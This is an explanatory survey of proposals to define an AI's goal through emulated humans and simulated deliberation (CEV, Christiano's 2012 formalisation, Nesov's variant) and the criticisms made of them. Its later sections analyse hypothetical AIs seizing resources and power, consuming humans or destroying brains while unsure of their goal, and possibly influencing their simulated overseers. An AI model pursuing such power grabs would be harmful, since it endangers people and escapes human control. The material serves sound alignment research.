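# Uploading humans and running simulated societies as an alternative to specifying human values for an AI's goal

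## What the proposal is and where it came from (1994 to 2011)

A powerful AI would need a goal, and nobody knows how to write human values down as one. Since the early 2000s a small group of researchers has looked for ways to avoid this problem by letting people supply the values themselves. In some proposals the AI's goal refers to what simulated people would decide after long deliberation. In others the AI provides the simulation, and the people inside it run their own affairs. Most proposals rely on *emulations*, also called uploads. An emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain and therefore behaves as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or built an AI with a goal of this kind, so the literature consists mostly of theoretical designs and arguments about whether they would work.

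### Why a list of values falls short

Much of the discussion assumes an AI with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The AI tries to make that number as high as possible, and anything the rule omits has no weight. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI trained to make humans smile. The AI may acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy as well as human smiles do, and then cover the solar system with the faces.

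Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought that longer lists would fail for the same reason. In his example, what humans care about is a sum of 245 components, U₁(x) to U₂₄₅(x). Programmers who give an AI ten commandments transfer at best rough versions of the first ten, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x). Some harm comes from the mismatch between V₁ and U₁. Far more comes from leaving out the other 235 components, because an AI that maximises the sum of the ten will give up any amount of the rest for a slight gain. The result might be a machine that keeps people from harm by sacrificing their liberty. Yudkowsky conceded that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, and the number 245 is only an illustration.

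Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, applied the same test to the better-known moral theories. They imagined a "Golem Genie" with vast power that enforces whatever principles it is given to the letter. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with the smallest minds that can feel pleasure, each on an endless loop. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it finds it easier to rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie on the ground. Adding rules to the goal would not help, since a capable optimiser would treat them as obstacles. Muehlhauser and Helm also did not trust a machine to learn ethics from examples, because it could pick up a coincidental pattern and apply it in situations nobody had foreseen.

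They also doubted that people know their own values well enough to list them. In one experiment they cited, researchers asked men which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and those who missed the switch readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

Muehlhauser and Helm called their thought experiments "intuition pumps" and said they could not show that every moral theory would fail. The case also depends on the genie taking instructions literally. Today's language models interpret ordinary requests with a fair amount of common sense, so the genie is a poor model of how machines read instructions. Training could still give a system a goal slightly different from the one its developers meant, and then understanding the instructions well would not help. How much damage a slight difference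 would do is disputed. The reading guide *Superintelligence 14* compares human value to a phone number, useless with one wrong digit, but adds that the degree to which this is true is controversial. The narrower claim that human values have no short description looks safer. Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. The list is long, and few of its items seem to have a simple definition that would separate the valuable form from a worthless imitation.

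### Defining the goal indirectly

*Indirect normativity* means giving an AI a procedure that determines its values, in place of a list of values. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, credited with it. The basic move is older than the name, and it fits in one line. Following Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, let *w* be a possible world and define

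U(*w*) = the score a person would give *w* after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then looks for the action *a* with the highest expected score, E[U(*w*) | do(*a*)], where "do(*a*)" means that the AI takes that action. The definition only has to determine the scores. Nobody has to know them in advance, because the AI can estimate them as it would any other unknown quantity.

Instead of describing a good world, the programmers now have to describe a person and a process of reflection, and say what would make the process "idealised". Emulations matter here because a recording of somebody's brain and a specification of the room the person deliberates in are at least the sort of thing one could write down in full. The first careful account of a society of emulations, however, had a different purpose.

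### Hanson's emulations

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to design a human-level AI. Robin Hanson had spent nine years in AI research, and his impression was that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people face. Hardware, meanwhile, kept improving. Copying a brain would need less insight than designing a mind:

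1. Researchers learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state in response to one another. They may remain ignorant of how the brain works on any larger scale.
2. They take a real brain apart and record each unit, its state and its connections.
3. They run the resulting model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole responds to a given input as the original brain would.

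Hanson compared this to "porting" software, which a programmer can move to a new machine without understanding it. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes freezing the brain, recording its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and loading the result into a simulation of neural behaviour. He explicitly assumes that a computer can reproduce what each component does.

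Hanson thought copying would have the most dramatic consequences. An emulated contract lawyer with no strong feelings about having duplicates would agree to a copy if the copy would find its life worth living, even if it had to start in debt for its own hardware. She would have reason to keep agreeing as long as wages stayed above the minimum that made such a life worthwhile. A few such lawyers would be enough to push the wage for contract law down to the lowest any of them would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers may end up as copies of one person.

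Hanson expected values to change along with wages. The uploads who multiplied would be those willing to work for little, who valued life even when it was hard or short, and who regarded losing a copy as no worse than forgetting a party. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out the most extreme and pliable candidates. Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whatever values brought a lineage the greatest long-term return on its investments. The upload era would end when human-level AI arrived at a competitive price, or when people understood brains well enough to modify them substantially.

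Hanson was not proposing a way to give an AI its goal, but his scenario bears on the later proposals. An emulation contains a person's judgement in a form that a computer can run, without anyone having to understand or define it. Under his assumptions about future hardware, Hanson worked out a case in which emulations run about 260 times faster than ordinary people, so a society of them would get through 260 years of discussion in one year. But he allowed that a mind might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. He was fairly cheerful about the prospect of emulations, since total wealth would rise and, with sensible taxes, almost everyone could gain. His economics also includes a route to *value drift*, a change in what people care about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. If nobody controls who makes copies, the society may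 end up with values that few of the people scanned would recognise, even if the scans are perfect.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky came to the subject through AI, and partly through fiction. He wrote that he began thinking along these lines after reading *Diaspora*, Greg Egan's novel about a future in which much of humanity lives as software. His paper starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky used the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

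The step from decision to volition is very short in the box example, but it is much longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer asked what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer. Chance events during those years might lead him to write quite different programs, and the Fred of today might not recognise his later self, whichever program he wrote.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI should consider what Fred would want if he had outgrown the hatred. It should also model people interacting with each other, since nobody forms values alone. The AI acts on the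 resulting wishes where they agree and leaves the options open where they diverge.

Yudkowsky described detailed models of individual minds, given new knowledge and years to think, to define the quantity that the AI should estimate. The AI could estimate it statistically without running anyone, concluding, for example, with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposition. He left open what to do if an accurate model of a person turned out to be a person.

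He also meant CEV to be temporary. It is an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what humanity would want to replace it with. This was his answer to people who proposed fixed principles for an AI, none of whom, he said, had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Its role as a starting procedure also distinguishes CEV from the moral theory in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which holds that "right" means whatever such an extrapolation would favour. Someone can reject that theory and still want an AI to start from CEV, and Yudkowsky himself denied that CEV's output would have any moral authority.

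Yudkowsky acknowledged gaps in the paper. The largest is the extrapolation itself, which he called "something complicated"; he described what he wanted and said that he was not describing how to get it. He did not specify how far into a hypothetical future the AI should look or in what order it should apply the changes. By default the AI would extrapolate everyone alive, but that choice is left to the programmers. The extrapolation might also show that humanity wants nothing coherent, in which case the AI should stop rather than force a result. The mathematician Olle Häggström later raised the worry that this would happen, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 23* notes. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no, but he did not decide whether the scheme needed one.

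Readers of the early drafts worried that if 80% of humanity, after extrapolation, still cared only for itself, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that CEV did not exclude this. He refused to add a bill of rights because, he argued, programmers who fix the outcome beforehand have taken over the world. His position is consistent, but it makes the scheme's safety depend on whether most people would care about others after extrapolation, which nobody has measured.

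Muehlhauser and Helm placed CEV among what philosophers call ideal preference theories, which identify a person's good with what that person would want under better conditions. They recommended the approach for AI and hoped that extrapolation would make values simpler and more consistent. They also granted that it does not solve the problem of specifying current human values, and asked how anyone could extract a coherent set of values from a brain as a starting point. Emulating the brain is one possible answer, since an emulation would keep the person's values without anyone having to extract them.

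### Three versions of the proposal

Emulation and indirect normativity can be combined in at least three ways. These differ in what the simulated people do, and so in what somebody must still tell the AI.

In the version closest to CEV, the AI's goal refers to what simulated people would decide, though the AI may reason about the simulation's result without running it. Christiano gave the first precise goal of this type in 2012, using an emulated person's conclusions in place of humanity's, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. This version requires programmers to specify whose judgement counts, the conditions of the deliberation, how to turn its result into a utility function, and how the AI should act while it is still unsure what the result would be.

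Alternatively, the AI runs emulated people and then hands them control. Because those people decide what happens next, the AI doesn't need a definition of a good future. It needs only the narrower goal of producing faithful emulations, giving them somewhere to live, and handing over control. Hanson expected that an emulation with no connection to a world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A narrow goal can still go wrong in the same way as the smiling goal. According to Chalmers, many people expect the first workable form of uploading to destroy the brain it scans. If the AI's goal doesn't require consent, the AI would have no reason to wait for volunteers. The programmers therefore have to specify whom the AI may emulate, what it must leave alone in the meantime, and when its role ends.

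In another version, people end up living in simulated worlds. Yudkowsky called this idea a "Nice Place to Live" and distinguished it from CEV, which he meant as a first procedure, but he admitted that he had confused the two when he first wrote the paper. He imagined a small set of background rules, rather like laws of nature, that people could learn and use while running their own lives. The AI would have to be given those rules, or a way to choose them, and a decision on what people may do to each other.

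Yudkowsky opposed starting with a private world for each person, governed by that person's wishes, although this seems the least intrusive choice. He argued that a collective procedure could later give everyone a separate world by vote, but that if people started in separate worlds, nobody could revise the rules dividing them. The programmers would also have to decide who counts as an individual. He gave the example of a six-month-old baby, whose mind does not contain the idea that it should grow into an adult. That idea comes from its parents and genes, so an AI that followed only the baby's own wishes might never let it grow up.

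## A goal defined by what an emulated person would conclude (2012)

Paul Christiano wrote most of his 2012 essay while visiting Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He wanted an indirect goal precise enough to put into a program. The person in his definition is one particular human brain, which reflects with the help of an unlimited computer.

He wanted to delegate the question partly because time might be short. If a catastrophe threatens, he argued, people should focus on avoiding death and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time. The emulated person can deliberate for as long as necessary, because the AI's goal is defined by what they conclude at the end.

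The construction has five steps:

1. Researchers record data about one person's brain.
2. They define H as the simplest model that fits the data. H is a mathematical description of the brain, and it settles how the brain would respond to a given input.
3. They define T, an idealised computer that H can use and that never runs out of memory or time.
4. They define U as the number that H, working with T, finally returns.
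5. They give an AI the goal of making U as high as possible.

Only the recordings and the AI exist physically. H, T and U are definitions, like "the billionth digit of π". The AI in the fifth step is the *outer AI*, which acts in the real world on a goal that simulated people determine.

The plan needs only a description of uploaded researchers, which programmers could write into an AI that starts out on modest hardware. An early critic treated the uploads themselves as a prerequisite, and compared the plan to building a city on the Moon in order to work on global warming there. Since nobody had an uploaded researcher or the hardware to run one, the critic argued, people might as well work on the problem directly.

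### Picking out one brain

Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of recordings. One is a table that lists every recorded response and produces gibberish for any other input, so it would be useless as a stand-in for the person. Christiano excluded such programs by asking for the simplest program that fits the data, which in this literature usually means the shortest. (The length of the shortest program that produces a given result is the result's *Kolmogorov complexity*.) The table grows with every hour of recording because it has to contain all the data, whereas a program that works the way the brain does stays roughly the same size. With enough data, the brain-like program should be shorter than the table, and it should respond to new inputs as the person would.

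Nobody has to find this program, because the words "the shortest program that fits these data" specify it even if searching through all programs would take longer than the universe will last. Hanson's route to emulation requires more work from researchers, who must first learn how each small unit of the brain behaves. Here they need only collect enough data that no wrong model could be both shorter than the correct one and equally accurate.

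A small error in an emulation could produce somebody who behaves nothing like the original. Christiano thought this fragility helped his case, because if small errors cause large differences in behaviour, a few observations are enough to rule out the faulty models. Flipping random bits in a computer's memory would ruin it, he argued, but that does not make an intact computer any harder to predict. The argument works for errors that would show up in the recordings, but the recordings would contain no evidence against a model whose error appears only after a century of deliberation.

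Using the simplest program raises a separate problem. Four months earlier, Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had pointed out that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not be a model of the person. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best way to reproduce the data may be to describe the whole universe and indicate where in it the person is. Such a program fits the data perfectly but doesn't describe the human in isolation. It covers only what the person actually did, while the construction depends on how they would react to a computer they never used. Christiano saw a similar difficulty if some other agent is simulating the person.

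Early readers took the recordings to be brain images. Christiano later summarised the idea differently, as putting a person in a box and taking the simplest model consistent with the inputs and outputs observed there. Bostrom called this arrangement the "crypt". Christiano added that the box had never really been necessary. Unlike an emulation, which is based on brain scans, a model based on inputs and outputs is an *imitation* and may match the person's behaviour without reproducing their brain.

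Rabinov (2023), in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, doubted that any model of a brain could be neutral about ethics, because somebody has to decide what to put in it. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity for hunger also helps them feel for others who suffer. Whoever supplies the brain will also have their own habits of thinking, just as Rabinov thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch. Each decision about what to include could change the conclusion reached after hundreds of years of reflection.

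Christiano's definition takes some of these decisions away from the programmers, since they do not assemble H by hand. If hunger affects the recordings, the shortest program has to reproduce its effects. But the programmers still have to decide what H feels while it works. A brain normally receives signals from a body, so they have to choose which signals to send, and Rabinov's objection applies in full to that choice.

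### The unlimited computer

T simply runs whatever program H gives it. Christiano said that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would be enough, as would a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. T has no goals and explains nothing, which addresses one reader's worry that an infinitely powerful computer might alter H to make its explanations easier, and that specifying a safe one might be as hard as building a safe AI. The remaining danger is that H writes a program that H cannot control.

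Because running time is unlimited, H could start a calculation that never ends. If H has to wait for the result, the process never returns a number and U has no value. A user of an ordinary computer would stop the program and start again, and T could do this automatically for anything that runs longer than, say, a million years. Christiano was willing to begin with such a limit but not to make it permanent, because he wanted the people inside to be able to run calculations of any length eventually. He also thought a complete safety net was impossible, because it would run into problems of self-reference.

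Another suggestion was to keep the limit and let T determine, in a single step, whether a given program would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this for every program, but his proof does not rule out the suggestion because T is imaginary. The change would make U harder for the outer AI to reason about, though the person who suggested it thought the added difficulty was small compared with the existing difficulty.

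### Why U is a single number

Christiano's U of 2012 is a single number fixed by H and T, whereas the function U(*w*) gives each possible world a score. It is not obvious how an AI could raise a number that a definition has already fixed.

It can do so because of what people can do with an unlimited computer. They can simulate worlds, including one that matches ours and contains the outer AI. They can watch what the AI does there and then return a high number if they approve or a low one if they do not. Suppose that the AI has two options, to cure a disease or to cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The simulated people examine a model of our world and find the AI in it. If its program chooses the cure they return 0.9, and if it chooses the faces they return 0.1. The AI, knowing roughly how such people think, can infer that U is 0.9 if its program chooses the cure and 0.1 otherwise.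 It therefore chooses the cure. In general it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

E[U | the AI's program chooses *a*].

The AI and the simulation are linked because the people inside the simulation are reasoning about the program the AI is running, even though no signal passes from the AI to the simulation. An AI that counted only the physical effects of its actions would miss this link, so the scheme needs a decision theory that accounts for it. Christiano had in mind *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent considers every place where its decision procedure appears, including in other people's simulations.

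The arrangement is like a trade between the outer AI and the simulated people. The AI can change our world, but its only goal is a high score, which the simulated people decide. They care about our world but can't affect it themselves. If the trade goes well, the AI improves our world in exchange for a high score.

Using a single number instead of U(*w*) spares the programmers the hard task of defining a "possible world" (an arrangement of particles, a whole history, or some mathematical structure) and saying how probable each one is. They can leave both to the people inside. Those people also gain detailed control over the AI. Christiano pointed out that they could reward it for replacing itself with an entirely different sort of agent, and that they could watch it reasoning about them before they chose a score. Whether the AI could exploit the same link to influence them is a separate question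 about the safety of the outer AI.

One critic objected that the simulated people cannot observe our world from inside T. To judge what the AI did, they must work out what our world is like by calculation alone, and the critic expected that no self-contained map of the world could replace observing it. Unlimited computing power helps, because the simulated people could simulate a vast number of possible universes and keep those that contain someone with H's memories. But many universes might pass that test, and the people would then have to decide how much weight to give each. The critic also saw no reason to think that something as simple as a real number could express what people care about.

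Rabinov instead describes U as a utility function that the emulated brain comes up with. In Christiano's version, the people could do this by agreeing on a function that scores worlds, applying it to the world they have simulated, and returning the result. In his later account on Arbital, Christiano went back to scores for possible worlds but left open whether it would be enough to have people score the AI's actions directly, as U′(*a*).

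### An exact definition that nobody can compute

Rabinov compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Anyone who knows what a prime is can understand this definition, and exactly one number fits it. Nobody will ever write that number down, because it has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. Mathematicians still know a good deal about it without counting the primes. For example, the prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below the limit is prime.

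Christiano hoped that an AI could treat U in the same way. H and T together are a *hypothetical simulation*, which the AI may reason about without running. He argued that if the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will avoid whatever people already suspect would be bad according to U, such as torturing humans. It could predict that torture would be judged bad without simulating centuries of reflection or working from raw brain data. People have good models of one another, and the AI could use those models or ask people. On Christiano's account, the AI only has to understand roughly what the definition is about.

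The comparison with primes is too reassuring. The estimate for primes rests on a theorem about how fast the relative error shrinks, and no such theorem exists for what a person would conclude after a thousand years with an unlimited computer. The AI would have to rely on ordinary judgement about people, which is fairly reliable on torture but much less reliable on the questions that the long deliberation was meant to answer.

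A reader wondered whether U would go out of date, since it refers to the brain of somebody alive today and humans may later change themselves a great deal. Christiano replied that H only starts the process and can use T to simulate many other kinds of mind, some quite exotic, including those humans might turn themselves into. U also depends on what those minds conclude, even though its definition was complete from the start.

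### How one person becomes a society

A person alone in a box for a hundred years, with a moral question to answer, might well become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. A faithful emulation would react in the same way. Christiano replied that this picture leaves out T. He expected H to begin by building an extremely pleasant environment to work in and then to create a community. He named three sources for its members:

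- copies of H itself
- emulations of other people
- people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth

Copies of H are the easiest people for H to emulate, but they share H's knowledge and blind spots. To emulate other people, H would have to obtain data about them. The third source needs no outside data, but it takes enormous amounts of computing. H would simulate worlds that start from simple physical laws, search for ones that resemble Earth, and take people from them. One critic thought that no moral person would do this, because a faithful simulation of Earth's history includes all the suffering in it, and a search through many worlds would produce some far worse than ours. H is in the same position as the people in those worlds, so H could not dismiss their suffering as hypothetical, though readers of the definition might.

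The resulting society lacks the scarcity that drove wages and values in Hanson's scenario, so nobody inside needs to earn a living or borrow to pay for a copy. Selection could still occur if some members made far more copies of themselves than others and the copies helped decide the result. The community would have to make its own rules about that, possibly early on.

The scheme depends on the first person, H, who must design an environment, create other people in the simulation and organise them to get work done, all while keeping everyone's values, including H's own, from drifting. A critic judged this far too hard for one individual. Another early worry was that the scheme might require a minimum level of intelligence. A village fool would presumably fail, and nobody knew how to show that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. The choice of subject therefore matters a great deal,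 but the definition of H fits any brain equally well.

### Nesov's version: run the team, then hand over control

Vladimir Nesov, who was working on decision theory for AI at the time, proposed a simpler and more general version. An emulated research team and its working environment make up what he called the initial program. The outer AI's task is to run this program for N cycles and then hand control of the world to whatever the program has become. By then, the team is supposed to have worked out how to build an AI with good values.

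Nesov wanted to get the benefits of *whole brain emulation*, the scanning and copying that Hanson had described, before people had developed it by ordinary means. The AI would supply whatever was missing. He thought this might be the third plausible way for things to go well. The other two were to work out how to build a safe AI before anyone could emulate brains, or to make sure that a project trying to build one led the field once emulation arrived.

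In both Nesov's and Christiano's versions, people inside a computation do the thinking about values, but the outer AI has a different job in each. Christiano's AI tries to raise a number and remains in charge, at least until the simulated people reward it for turning into something else. It may never run the simulation, whereas Nesov's AI must, because its task is to run the team and then hand over control to it. Nesov also sets a length, N, for the deliberation. If N is too small, the AI hands the world to the team before the project has finished.

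Christiano said that similar reasoning had led him to his own proposal, but he found the goal of yielding control hard to define and regarded his number as the default way to try to implement it. Programmers writing down Nesov's goal would have to say what it means for a program to control the world and when the AI has finished giving control away. If the goal is instead a number that the people inside can raise or lower, they can settle those matters themselves.

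Nesov acknowledged that nothing in the AI's goal represents human values until the N cycles are over. Its goal is to run the simulation, which gives it no reason to protect the people outside, so it might destroy the rest of the human world while securing computers and energy. He allowed that making this stage safe might be as hard as the original problem. The plan is bad for anyone alive when the AI starts, but he still counted it as a possible success if the AI was certain to hand over control at the end, since the team's successors would then decide what happened to everything that was left.

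Nesov also divided the work into two problems, which apply to Christiano's version too. The first is to make the outer AI's goal refer correctly to the result of a particular program. The second is to set up the program so that its result is worth having. Nesov wanted the second part kept simple, since its purpose is to do basic philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do. He wanted the designers to concentrate on safeguards for that research and on preventing the team inside the simulation from building a dangerous AI of its own. The first part leaves less room for correction, because the AI will keep optimising for whatever the program produces and nobody can stop it.

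### How much Christiano claimed for it

Christiano did not think his formalisation was an adequate solution. To his knowledge, though, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, which requires that a goal not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without any caveats or restrictions. A goal that meets this bar could still have terrible consequences that take some thought to discover. Yudkowsky's goal of making people smile is precise enough to pursue but clearly fails to meet the bar. CEV might do better, but nobody had specified it precisely enough to find out.

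Christiano did not want anyone to run an AI with this goal. He wanted critics to be able to say exactly what was wrong with it. They could trace an endless calculation to a fault in T, and a program that describes the whole universe to a fault in the definition of H. Objections to CEV could rarely be so specific. Christiano later said that the details had changed so much that he had never settled on a name for the proposal. He considered the more important part to be finding out what a person would decide by placing them, hypothetically, in a favourable environment, which he called "explicit" extrapolation.

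Rabinov thought the precision was partly an illusion. In his view, the proposal replaces the question of what is right with questions such as how long to run the simulation, about which people have no useful intuitions. He also objected to making one person a "philosopher-sovereign" and preferred CEV because it consults everybody. The second objection seems right, and the mathematics doesn't address it. Somebody would have to choose whose brain to emulate, and the choice would be extremely controversial. The objection about running time is weaker against Christiano's version, in which the people inside the simulation return the number when they are ready.

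Rabinov also objected that the scheme assumes *consequentialism*, the view that whether an action is right depends only on its results. The outer AI does maximise a score, but if the simulated people came to believe that an AI should follow strict rules whatever the results, they could give the highest score to an AI that rebuilt itself to do so.

His last objection is based on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to maximise it. If the brain settles on a utility function that is close to the right one but not identical, an AI that maximises it may produce a world very far from the right one. Christiano's use of a single number offers some protection, because the people inside can examine what the AI does before they score it, and would notice a solar system full of smiley faces. That protection fails if their own judgement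 has gone wrong, because the AI would then work towards whatever they mistakenly approved of.

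## Whether an AI could act safely on such a goal

Even if the simulated people judge well and return the number their designers would have hoped for, the outer AI still has to choose its actions without knowing that number, and it has to behave acceptably while it works out what the number depends on. Much of the early criticism of Christiano's proposal, in the online discussions that followed his essay, concerned this AI rather than the simulated people.

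### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

Christiano hoped that the AI could reason about U roughly as people do. He added that this assumes the process works, and for the reasons its designers believe.

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who first proposed updateless decision theory, answered with a counterexample that uses a *cryptographic hash*, a string of characters that a fixed procedure produces from a piece of data. Anyone with the data can compute the hash quickly, but the only known way to recover the data from the hash is to try possible inputs one by one. In Dai's version, the programmers replace the brain recordings in the AI's goal with their hash, which is long enough that no other data would match it. They then define H as before, except that it starts by searching through all possible recordings until one matches the hash.

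U is still the same number, because the search would find the same recordings. People who know where the hash came from can still say that U probably counts torture as bad, but an AI that has only the formal definition cannot. The definition doesn't include how the programmers obtained the hash, so as far as the AI can tell, it might come from a brain, a weather station or a random number generator. Christiano therefore could not simply assume that the AI can reason about U in every way that people can.

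Christiano's essay had already suggested that an AI that could not do the reasoning itself could borrow people's models of one another, or ask them. Dai also doubted this fallback. To copy human reasoning, the AI would first have to form a usable model of a human. He found this implausible, even with readable brain data, if the AI's first computers were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed for brain emulation. He also did not see what the AI could ask, since nobody knows how to formalise "torture".

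Dai's doubt about modelling people has less force now, because language models have learned from text to predict much of what people say about right and wrong, without brain data or a formal definition of torture. The problem of the hash is harder to dismiss. If the recordings still existed, an AI could pass Dai's test by finding them, computing their hash and checking that it matches the string in its goal. It could then be almost certain what the search would find. But its developers would have to build it to infer mathematical facts from objects in the world and to act on those inferences.

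Christiano himself had doubts about this step. He imagined the AI treating its surroundings as a draw from a *universal distribution*, which gives some probability to every world a program could produce and more to those with shorter programs. He was not sure that an AI with such a complicated goal would adopt this assumption, or that it could reason about where its goal came from. If it did adopt the assumption, it might decide it was in a simulation whose owner had perverse motives, and draw very different conclusions from everything it observed. He expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory to avoid both problems, but nobody had formulated one.

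Dai suggested that the AI could also take the right probability distribution from the hypothetical person. Nesov agreed, but pointed out that nobody knows what the probabilities should range over, or whether probabilities are the right tool. He wanted the AI to start with principles that were good enough to act on and open to fundamental correction as the research inside the simulation went on. This helps only if the starting principles already let the AI infer something about what the people inside would conclude. Years later, Christiano defined utility through easier predictions about people living in the real world. He said then that a basic concern with the 2012 version was that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract goal.

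Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, thought the difficulty was more fundamental than missing evidence. Computer scientists sort problems into *complexity classes* by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Kosoy asked which class a goal must belong to before anyone can build an AI that pursues it. Her main tool was the *optimal predictor*, an algorithm whose estimates of a quantity are as good as those of any efficient algorithm. In her framework every function has an optimal predictor, but the predictor generally needs "advice", which is information prepared beforehand, and preparing it can take as much computation as computing the function. In that case, the obstacle would prevent people from building the AI in the first place.

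Some functions avoid this problem. Kosoy called a function *generatable* if one can produce, with little computation, inputs together with outputs that are correct on average. Factoring is a rough example. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply a few primes and write down the product with its factors. An algorithm can learn from such examples. Nobody can calculate even one example for U, because that would mean running the whole deliberation.

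Kosoy also considered whether a predictor that works for a larger class of problems could predict U. If one predictor without advice worked for every problem solvable in exponential time, the resources needed to predict U would grow only with a power of the logarithm of the deliberation's running time. For a deliberation of 10³⁰ steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 100. She thought such a predictor unlikely to exist, and found no structure in Christiano's construction that would let a weaker one work.

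Christiano agreed that no known technique could implement such an abstract goal, and that the AI almost certainly could not have an optimal predictor for it. But he argued that the AI didn't need one, because people can pursue abstract goals while fighting for survival or gathering resources as effectively as anyone else. Kosoy answered that people can do this only for special goals, because their sense of which mathematical claims are likely comes from claims with short proofs and would be unreliable for other claims. Christiano conceded that probably no short proof constrains the outcome of an elaborate reflection. He still thought that a person could try to bring about whatever would be chosen through that reflection, "to the best of their abilities", and that this was good enough.

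His reply is convincing about people. Someone who set out to do whatever humanity would approve of after a thousand years of thought might not know the ideal population size, but would know to prevent a nuclear war. The reply is less convincing about machines, because nobody knows how to train one to have that motive. Christiano made a related point against Kosoy's own approach. Suppose people strongly object to text that contains a hidden message, but nobody can tell which text contains one. They know what they want, but they can't score the AI's outputs, so they can't train it to comply. A trainer using U would have the same problem with every question that only the full deliberation would settle.

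The Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated part of this as an open problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, put *logical uncertainty* on the institute's research agenda. An agent is logically uncertain when it has to assign probabilities to statements that are already true or false but that it has not worked out, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. The paper lists the topic under the design of highly reliable agents, separately from the specification of values. A flawless definition of U would belong to the specification of values, and the AI would still need a sound way to estimate U's result.

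### What the AI does before it understands U

An AI that knows little about U still has reason to seek more computers, which would help it learn what U depends on, and more control over the world, which would help with almost any goal it might turn out to have. Nesov called such a system "eventually friendly". Its goal is correct, but the definition is so complicated that the AI stays uncertain about it for some time. Meanwhile, it may sacrifice things it later learns it values in order to gain power.

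An invented case makes the risk easier to judge. The AI can put every available resource to use, including those people need to live, or it can spare people at a cost of 1% of the resources. It is 95% sure that the simulated people would return 0 for a future without humans. It gives the other 5% to the possibility that they would be indifferent to human survival and would score only the share of resources in use. The expected scores are:

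Sparing people: 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.99

Consuming them: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The AI spares people without waiting for the deliberation to end, and it doesn't need to be close to 95% sure that they matter. In this case, it does better by sparing them whenever its confidence that they matter exceeds the share of resources needed to spare them, which is 1%.

An AI in the situation Dai's hash example describes has no such belief. It may consider it just as likely that U gives 0 to a future *with* humans. Sparing people then has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 and consuming them has an expected score of 0.5, so the AI consumes them for a gain of 0.005. If it can postpone the decision and learn the truth first, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.995, which gives it a strong reason to do nothing irreversible. But the same reason applies to every pebble on Earth,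 since the AI doesn't know which things U is about. It cannot preserve everything and also build the computers it needs to find out. It might keep only a detailed record of each person and use their atoms for something else.

Christiano claimed that his goal would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. For the early period, that is true only if the AI has roughly the first set of beliefs, which Dai thought it would. Our world matters to this AI only because the simulated people care about it. Dai argued that an AI clever enough to see why it should take over our world could probably also see that it shouldn't destroy our world in the process. He was more worried that an AI with realistic hardware would fail to do anything.

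The argument has a gap, because an AI might want computers just to study U, before it learns that anyone in the simulation cares about Earth. Nesov feared that if the definition were impossibly complicated, this period of study might never end, and the AI would use up the universe without producing anything of value. Dai objected that CEV, or any other goal of similar complexity, has the same flaw. Nesov agreed that this was possible but saw a difference in degree. Designers who had solved more of the problem themselves would launch their AI with some technical understanding of human values, perhaps enough to prevent a massacre, whereas this plan starts without any.

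Other readers worried about the resources the simulation itself would use. The AI is free to reason about U without running anything, but it might find that only a full run gives good answers, and convert the universe into computers to carry it out. One of them added, sardonically, that it might find people's brains a convenient source of data. Much depends on how the programmers phrase the goal. If the AI's final goal is to carry out the process, it will do so no matter how many resources that takes. If its goal is to satisfy the result, it has reason to compute only as long as a better estimate is worth the resources used. Christiano's goal is of the second kind, whereas Nesov's version requires the AI to complete N cycles.

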